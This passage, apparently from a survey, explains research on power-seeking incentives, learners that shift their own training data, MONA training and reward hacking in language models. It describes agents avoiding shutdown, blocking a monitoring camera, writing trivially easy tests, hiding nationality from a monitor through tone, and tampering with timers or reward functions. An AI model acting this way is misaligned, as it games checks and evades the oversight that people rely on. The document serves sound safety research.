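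Suppose Pac-Man's run can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Each setting assigns them the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the procedure picks the outcome with the highest utility. For every setting that makes the ghost best, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. These new settings are all different, so at least twice as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. In general, suppose *n* rearrangements each turn every setting that leads to one set of outcomes into a setting that leads to a second set, and never produce the same setting twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the fork, *n* is three, which gives the three-quarters.

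This argument does not require the procedure to maximise anything, since picking one of the three endings at random also favours survival. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Whether most settings favour keeping options open depends on whether they assign values to actions or to outcomes. In Turner and Tadepalli's example from the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions at the start and is assumed to die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the setting assigns a value to each first action, four-fifths of settings favour some other action, and the player dies. If the setting assigns values to later outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because most outcomes are possible only if the player survives. Rewarding actions directly therefore need not produce a tendency to survive.

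Training is also a procedure in this sense, since designers put in a reward function and get out a policy. Whether it is retargetable depends on which policies it can find. DQN could not learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards for collecting items would have made it leave. A method that can explore three more rooms might train an agent to fetch a sword from one of them. If keys are worth more than swords, the agent might stay in the first room and take the key there, but swapping the two values would send it out for the sword.

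Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a method is useful only if designers can direct it at different tasks. They support this with partly informal arguments about the game, and call their extension of these arguments to advanced agents speculative. They suggest that training such agents on different rewards would give them different internal goals, as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change what that person cares about.

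### Goals that fit the training data

Training shapes how an agent behaves in familiar situations, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only training-compatible goals. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's actions in every state it visited during training are optimal for that goal. They assume that training gives the agent an internal objective in the form of a reward function. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible goals.

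The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of new states therefore doesn't change its behaviour in training, so a compatible goal stays compatible however those rewards are rearranged.

Shutdown pays its reward once, while other states may pay repeatedly. Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal, and there is a room *k* steps away where the agent could stay. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the room makes carrying on optimal, provided that the discounted number of visits to the room is greater than 1:

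γ*ᵏ*⁻¹ / (1 − γ) > 1

If *n* such states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of compatible goals. A higher discount factor γ brings more states within range. At γ = 0.9 the room can be up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 up to 459.

In the fork example, how often the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on the reward convention. Suppose the left-hand path is shutdown, which now gives its reward only once, and γ is 0.9. The formula guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown for at least three-quarters of goals. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, it does so for more than 99.9 per cent, because staying in the best room on the right yields nine times that room's reward in total. But if the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, every room gives a negative reward at each step, and the agent chooses shutdown for about 85 per cent of goals. Krakovna and Kramar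 rule this out by assuming that no reward is negative.

They also assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. This lets them predict behaviour in situations that training never covered, but they take for granted that the agent has an internal objective and will pursue it competently in states unlike any it has seen.

### Rewards that nobody draws at random

Neither the rewards designers choose nor the goals networks learn are drawn at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements of a reward are likelier than others in practice. Suppose training produces a goal that ranks the left-hand room first nine times in ten, and otherwise produces a random goal, which sends the agent right 75 per cent of the time. The agent then goes right only 7.5 per cent of the time overall. Three quarters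 of the possible reward functions still favour going right, but that proportion predicts the agent's behaviour only in the one case in ten where training fails.

Restricting the count to compatible goals answers part of this objection, because it allows training to shape behaviour in every familiar state. But it still assigns rewards to new states independently of those in familiar ones. A network that has learned to assign a high value to the end of a level will probably do the same in a new level, as the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues seemed to do. Such regularities might make the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown higher or lower than *n*/(*n* + 1).

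Another reply is that training selects for goals that call for power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a very capable policy with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. The reward for behaving well would then reinforce the misaligned goals. This argument does not rely on random draws, but it assumes that the policy already has such goals and can predict its supervisors' reactions. Reward would equally reinforce a policy that behaved well for its own sake, so the argument shows that training might fail to remove misaligned goals, not that it selects for them.

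*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the optimistic possibility that developers who try to prevent unintended power-seeking in AI systems will find it fairly easy. Human power-seeking might be poor evidence about this, because nobody was trying to prevent it as humans evolved. The report still expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default. This prediction applies to systems that already have internal objectives and use them to plan, a much narrower class than systems that score well on a reward.

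### Different goals, different means

Even if most goals favour some kind of power, they may favour different kinds. A chemist might want a laboratory and a politician might want allies, so an observer who knows only that someone wants power cannot tell which they will choose. According to Tarsney, the philosopher Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. The philosopher Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney says both philosophers mainly argue that convergence on power lacks support, and do not claim to refute it.

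Tarsney partly defends the idea in a more general setting, where agents move through a tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals treats them as a random draw in which no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value. Tarsney shows that power is then a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, though to different degrees. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

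Paths cannot always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. Suppose that going left lets an agent choose outcome A or B for certain. Going right lets it choose C, D or E, but a coin flip then determines whether it gets its choice or F. If the agent wants exactly one of the six outcomes and is indifferent among the rest, right is better for four of the six possible goals. If it wants to avoid exactly one outcome, right is never better, and left is better when that outcome is F. Neither path gives more power for both kinds of goal, so an observer would need to know something about the goal to predict the choice.

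Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could get the one it most wanted, whatever its goals, so no other position would serve it better. The prediction is therefore least reliable for the modest choices that current systems mostly face. He leaves open whether training can reliably remove a tendency to seek power.

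### When gains do not last

A changing environment can weaken or strengthen the case for keeping options open, depending on whether the agent can influence the change. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a published result.

Suppose that at each step, whatever the agent does, there is a probability *h* that an accident wipes out its gains and ends its chances of earning more. A reward *t* steps away is then worth (1 − *h*)*ᵗ* times as much as before, so the effective discount is γ(1 − *h*). The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps of constant reward that the whole future is worth. With γ = 0.99 and *h* = 0.1, the effective discount is 0.891, and the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9.

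Now lengthen the hall on the right-hand path into a corridor that pays nothing. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand path is optimal for these shares of reward functions:

| Extra steps to reach the three rooms | No accidents | *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 67% |
| 5 | 71% | 42% |
| 20 | 61% | 7% |

When accidents are frequent and unavoidable, options that take 20 steps to reach are rarely worth the walk.

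The result is different if the agent can reduce the risk. Suppose it is in a room that gives one point per step. If it does nothing about the risk, its expected discounted return is 9.2. Suppose it can instead spend some steps without reward installing a lock that cuts *h* from 0.1 to 0.01. Once the lock is in place, its expected discounted return is 50.3. Installing the lock is worthwhile if it takes up to 14 steps, even though an accident may happen during the work. An agent whose actions also affect its later training may have further ways to protect what it has.

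Uncertainty about future goals also makes options more valuable. Suppose a user will ask the agent to be in one of the four rooms, each with equal probability, but only after the agent has chosen a path. Going right lets it comply three times in four, and going left only once in four. These fractions, which were shares of reward functions, are now a single agent's probabilities of success. An agent trained to carry out whatever request arrives should therefore go right, because keeping options open is part of doing that task well.

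This holds only if the agent's score depends on the goal it will have later. Tarsney's example is an agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If someone changed its goal to minimising them, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. The goal-conditioned agents in the world-model theorem need not have such a present goal.

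### Fixed objectives and capable optimisers

The fork theorem treats the reward as arbitrary, but real designers provide some information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information would be enough to make a very capable agent safe. In their model the objective is consequentialist, meaning the reward depends only on the outcome. The designer has a true reward for each outcome but gives the agent only a proxy, fixed in advance. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises the expected proxy reward.

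Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines, both measured by the designer's true reward. The first is the value of the best policy one could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected value if a capable agent maximised a reward function chosen without that information. The robot might then rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second baseline is far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold *V* between the two.

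They prove that, to keep the expected value at or above *V*, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*p*) × [ *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*)) ]

Here *b* is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under that baseline. *p* is the greatest chance that an informed agent could produce a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is largest. With *V* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable in more than one in a million environments, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. It must in effect include a long list of safe outcomes, because any single one will usually be out of reach.

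Those 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of less than 300 kilobytes, so the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues think they may be. They consider an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They guess that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of them, but they have not measured either quantity.

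In the same example, the proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. A capable agent could reduce the count by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted, so the danger in this model comes from the agent's competence. Designers could fix this loophole once they found it, but they could not list every loophole in advance.

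The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's, but people's preferences are not independent in this way. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the minimum number of bits required can stay just as large. Their argument assumes that when one outcome in a cluster is attainable, all of them are. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. At least one of them is then attainable 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. A minimum that small would remove the proof that a safe proxy is hard to write, though it would not show that writing one is easy. The result therefore depends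 heavily on whether an agent that cannot reach one good outcome can usually reach a similar one.

Another theorem concerns weaker agents, which balance maximising the proxy against staying close to the uninformed policies of the first baseline. If those policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then however few bits the designer can pass on, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure do better than the baseline. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, because some pressure helps and too much leads to catastrophe. The proof shows that a suitable amount exists but not how to find it. Developers similarly limit optimisation pressure when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

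The catastrophe theorem assumes that the agent optimises a fixed objective, and Marklund and colleagues do not prove that training produces such an agent. They point out that developers often deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. These systems can fall far short of the theorem's agent, which finds the best policy for whatever environment it is in. The frozen CoinRun agent, for example, could not follow a coin to a new place. The theorem also does not cover designers who keep revising the objective as they watch the agent, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as one way to reduce the risk.

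### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Keeping options open is a means, at least in the fork, but designers can mistakenly turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an example with three states, here called the waiting room, the doorway and the prize. An agent that tries to leave the waiting room has a small probability of succeeding at each step. It loses one point at the doorway, where it can stay or go on to the prize and then return to the waiting room.

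Suppose the prize is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the designer's proxy gives the agent one point for being in the doorway, because reaching it is a sign of progress. A full cycle then earns 21 points in 102 steps under the proxy, or about 0.21 a step, while standing in the doorway earns one point every step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stand in the doorway forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward, at −1 a step.

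A doorway reward of just 0.2 points, 1 per cent of the prize, would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two features of the environment. The agent can't return often to the state with the high reward, but it can stay as long as it likes in a state that merely leads there. Additions of the form γΦ(next cell) − Φ(current cell) would leave the best policy unchanged here, as they do in the grid world, because they don't reward an agent for standing still in a state of high Φ.

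The mistake can arise even when nobody writes the proxy by hand. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program infers rewards from their choices. People may prefer a clip that ends in the doorway because they expect the prize to follow, but the program assigns the reward to the doorway itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps and judge them by what they expect to follow, the inferred reward matches the long-run value of each state instead of its immediate reward.

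In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it was rewarded for being close to the key. An agent might come to avoid shutdown in a similar way. If its designers want it to shut down and reward each step towards doing so, it may stay on to keep collecting those rewards, even if it has no further task to complete. Its behaviour could look the same as that of an agent protecting its options, just as someone who saw the game agent only while it was climbing could not have told whether it was heading for the key or the top rung.

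## Learners whose actions change their later training data

In the two-armed bandit, the arms swapped regardless of what the agent did. A learner can also cause such changes itself, by affecting the people or machines that produce its later training data. Whether training rewards this influence depends on which of its consequences count towards the score. Designers may decide which consequences count without realising it, when they divide time into episodes or decide how to choose between trained programs.

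### One click today for three tomorrow

Suppose a program recommends articles to a reader. Each day is one episode, and the score is the number of articles the reader opens, normally ten. The program can include an alarming story. The reader skips it, which costs one click today, but worries enough to open three more articles tomorrow. If *a* is 1 on days with the story and 0 on other days, the day's score is

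10 − *a*(today) + 3*a*(yesterday)

Suppose the program learns a single probability *p* of showing the story, using the REINFORCE rule from the bandit. If the rule credits each choice only with that day's clicks, yesterday's bonus makes no difference, because the program receives it whatever it does today. Showing the story then looks one point worse than leaving it out, so *p* falls towards 0. If the rule also credits each choice with the next day's clicks, showing the story looks two points better, and *p* rises towards 1.

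The same reversal happens when designers choose between finished programs. Over *N* days with a new reader, a program that never shows the story scores 10*N*, and one that always shows it scores 12*N* − 3. The second program scores 1 point less than the first over one day, 1 point more over two days and 197 points more over a hundred. The stated task is to get the reader to open articles, whatever the number of days. The second program raises its own later scores by changing the reader, although it stores only one number and has no representation of the reader.

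### Selection by an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study changes that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, as the program does when it learns from each day's clicks alone.

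Krueger and colleagues' main test has the same structure as the example. At each step an agent either cooperates, which lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step, or defects. REINFORCE trains the agent's single parameter with a discount of zero, so the agent should learn to defect. The researchers trained such agents alone and also inside an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth.

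Agents trained alone almost never learned to cooperate. Agents trained with the outer loop often did, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons, even though the reward was the same. A prediction task gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all variation from the other at the next step. This increased the current squared error by at least 0.25 but made the next prediction easier. Learners often did this when trained with the outer loop, but not under ordinary training.

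The outer loop compared learners by their reward on the most recent step, not by their total reward over time. The article example shows how this can still favour programs that keep showing the alarming story. Suppose five programs, each with its own reader, show the story every day and score 12. Each evening, an outer loop copies the best-scoring program over the worst. One program then stops showing the story. It scores 13 that day, because its reader is still worried from the day before, and the outer loop copies it over another program. From the third day, both programs without the story score 10 while the others score 12, and by the fifth evening the outer loop has replaced them both.

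In this example, daily comparisons preserve the habit but would not start it, because a lone program that began showing the story would score 9 on its first day and be replaced immediately. If the outer loop compares programs only every second evening, its score has reached 12 by the time of the comparison, and the habit spreads.

A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero sometimes learned to cooperate without any outer loop. It mostly cooperated when it had also cooperated on the previous step, so its estimated value for cooperating included rewards produced by the earlier cooperation. It learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, and only after Krueger and colleagues had fixed the starting state and given it one artificial memory. Otherwise it always learned to defect. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, though the experiment gives little reason to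 think such failures are common.

### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that each moves on before it can benefit from its own influence. If the five programs exchange readers every night, one that leaves out the story gets a reader whom another program has worried, and scores 13. The program that gets the calm reader it left behind scores 9, so the outer loop now copies the program that leaves the story out.

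In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons. Ten agents compared at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

A third experiment simulated news recommendation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. An outer loop that selected 20 recommenders for accuracy produced accurate ones sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this, because once accuracy passed 60 per cent, recommenders in the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones outside it. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. The copies of the environment had drifted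 apart, so a recommender that moved to a new one met readers who needed different recommendations. Krueger and colleagues built the readers' malleability into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about the outer loop and not about real readers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can alter its own data just by publishing its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a two-step loop in which someone optimises a model and its deployment then shifts the data.

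Suppose an app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road. Some drivers then avoid the road, so the actual delay averages 20 − θ/2 minutes. If the app starts with a forecast of 0 and refits to the latest data each week, its next forecasts are 20, 10, 15 and 12.5. They settle at 13.3, where the forecast equals the average delay it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model stable if no other model does better on the data that result from deploying it. They reproduce a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error, the data must move by less than the forecast does. Here the average delay moves half as much as the forecast, so the forecast's distance from 13.3 halves every week. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, each correction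 would overshoot by more than the last.

A stable forecast may not have the smallest error. Suppose the delay usually has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, but a forecast of 15 minutes or more deters so many drivers that the standard deviation falls to 1 minute. The stable forecast of 13.3 minutes is right on average and has a mean squared error of 36. A forecast of 15 minutes leads to an average delay of 12.5 minutes, so it is 2.5 minutes too high on average, but its mean squared error is 2.5² + 1², or 7.25.

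Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing error:

error after deployment = error on current data + change in error due to the shift

They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". Steering here covers any helpful shift in the data, even if the predictor never varies its actions to overcome an obstacle. Moving the forecast from 13.3 to 15 raises the error on current data from 36 to 38.8, but the shift then lowers it by 31.5, so the improvement comes entirely from steering.

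Weekly refitting will not settle on 15, because 15 fits the data produced by a forecast of 13.3 worse than 13.3 does. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stable models can perform extremely badly once their effects on the data are taken into account, and that a learner must anticipate those effects to do better. Designers can also reward steering even if the learner does not anticipate its effects. If they try different forecasts in similar cities and keep the one with the smallest error, they will choose the exaggerated warning.

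Checking whether predictions come true would not always reveal a problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor's forecasts can match the outcomes they cause, in a strong statistical sense, while its error is the highest of any predictor in its class. Designers sometimes intend a predictor to steer outcomes, and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that they can use the loss to encourage good outcomes as well as accuracy. If the app's loss were the delay, for example, discouraging drivers would be the intended behaviour.

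### Whose preferences count

A learner trained on a person's judgements can change the standard by which that person judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this as a Markov decision process whose reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the learner can influence.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates further conspiracy theories at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old self. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him loses 100 points at first and gains 100 at every later step, so it is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the environment's state makes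 the rules fixed again, but leaves open whether the original Bob or the believer should judge the result.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

| Whose evaluation counts | A problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even when there is only one step |
| The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
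| The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | May leave little to do except nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
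| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Rules out every action in Bob's case |

Using a person's initial preferences does not prevent a system from influencing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write. His preferences then change, and he loses 10 points at every step by his new preferences.

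A longer horizon can make influencing people more rewarding for a system. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible sets of preferences, when the system can cause a predictable and permanent switch from one to the other. If the switch allows higher average ratings in the long run, causing it is optimal over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss. For example, if the switch loses 1,000 points once and then gains one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. But a short horizon favours other kinds of influence. Clickbait brings clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

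These small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The examples assume that the designers know exactly how a person's preferences would change, so the difficulty remains even with this knowledge.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

An early action can also help to earn a later reward within a single episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that removes the reward for doing so. The method credits an action with its immediate reward but replaces the rewards that follow with an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

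In the grid world, an agent trained on immediate points alone would have no reason to walk towards A from three cells away. If the overseer's approval equalled the discounted value of the next cell, the agent would again learn the optimal table, because immediate reward plus approval would equal the quantity that the Bellman equation maximises. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can therefore act with foresight that comes from the overseer.

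Experiments on three tasks compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

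In the second task, the model judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text. In the data, the right decision always matched nationality, but matched whether the applicant had money to spare only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

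The monitor probably wasn't what caused the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third task was a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Agents with long optimisation horizons learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the released data for neural networks trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to the double score in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, while MONA led to the intended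 behaviour in 99.9 per cent and never to the double score.

### How outcomes return through approval

The result depends on how the overseer determines the approval score. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The model then got no credit in training for its own later rewards, but it still learned to convey nationality through tone because this influenced the frozen copy's decision. If the overseer instead relied on a prediction market's forecast of the outcome, traders might notice the hidden signal and expect a high score, leading the overseer to approve the signal unknowingly.

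An overseer who relies on personal judgement avoids this, but the system performs less well. AlphaGo once played a Go move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so training with MONA would have been unlikely to produce it. MONA discourages plans that overseers do not understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

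MONA also does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward immediately, such as flattering a user or writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. It does not guarantee that an agent will avoid schemes that take several steps, either, because the first step may look good to the overseer.

Heath tested approval from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer. Two classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the camera trick, and the approval was the difference between their estimates. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that rarely achieves anything has had little chance to discover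 the trick, so the experiment does not show whether learned approval would remain safe with full training.

### Later data and later credit

A learner can change its later training data without earning reward for it. The traffic app that refits every week adapts to the delays it causes, but nothing in the refitting favours forecasts that cause convenient delays. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) distinguishes updating a model, which leaves the data unchanged, from deploying it, which shifts the data. Training rewards the shift only if its effects enter a comparison that determines which actions to strengthen or which learners to keep, and that comparison credits the effects to the learner that caused them.

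Training therefore rewards a learner's influence only when the effects fall within the longest period over which any such comparison credits the learner for them. That period can extend far beyond the end of an episode. Suppose a company trains its recommender on single days with a discount of zero, then keeps whichever version brings in the most clicks over three months. The period is then three months, whatever the training code specifies. Context swapping can leave the comparison just as long, but it passes the benefit of a learner's influence to another learner. MONA shortens the period to a single step, as long as approval does not depend on outcomes.

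Training still rewards influence that takes effect before the boundary, such as clickbait, which works within a single step. A boundary also affects only the training it is applied to. Farquhar and colleagues point out that other training may already have given a model a character that could lead it to pursue schemes MONA does not reward.

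## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually apply reinforcement learning last. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. The grader can be a second model that imitates human ratings, or a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs unit tests (short programs that check whether code works). Researchers call training on such automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

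Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has learned from text what tests, graders and rewards are before it receives its first reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this habit earns the same score as doing what they intended.

### Reward hacking and the aim of getting reward

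Language models often earn reward in ways that nobody intended, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a function may look at the unit tests and write code that just returns the expected answers. Some people took reward hacking as evidence against Turner's 2022 argument that training on reward does not by itself make an agent aim at reward.

In 2025 Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model produces high-scoring output in an unintended way, such as those hard-coded answers. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner argued that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, whereas his earlier argument concerned only reward optimisation. He cited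 an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead their model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That experiment tests only for tampering. A model could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and Turner acknowledged that nobody knew how to test for this reliably. Even when a model mentions reward in its written reasoning, it may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating claims about AI from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

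Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it arose early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know about reward. Language models already know about reward before this training begins, so it can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. By 2025 Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than before, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems seek reward. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it. To refute this prediction, a system would have to choose reward over completing its task in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied settings, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

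Commenters questioned how much this distinction settles. One agreed that models such as OpenAI's o3 would probably not short-circuit their own reward, but thought they want, in a weak sense, to solve the task, because they try new tricks that training never rewarded. For such a model, solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and can include tampering with the tests. If this tendency keeps growing, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimisation.

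Another commenter mentioned a model that had to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. This looks like an attack on the reward signal, but it could also be seen as an extreme case of specification gaming. A third commenter suggested asking where the model intervenes on the path from the world to the reward. On that view, the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be, and the function itself remains intact. The commenter accepted that some cases would be borderline.

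A model might also pursue something close to reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several such aims. One model might seek reward over a whole episode, another the discounted rewards that follow a single action, and another its own selection for deployment. The first two aims lead to the same behaviour if training gives a single reward at the end of each episode.

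Developers could look for some of these aims with what the essay calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model control of its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that aims only at its current reward should accept, while one that aims to be deployed should decline, because accepting might prevent its deployment. Either might disbelieve the offer, so a refusal to tamper is weak evidence of the model's aims.

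### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a method for measuring reward-seeking that does not depend on tampering or on what a model writes about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. If those beliefs guide its behaviour, changing them should change what it does.

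The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a certain preference. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents described what each party prefers but never how an AI responds, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation. Stating a false preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. For example, when a prompt set the grader against the user, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

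Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would leave the result ambiguous, because the model might infer that users share the grader's preference and try to please the users. This happened in early experiments, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences.

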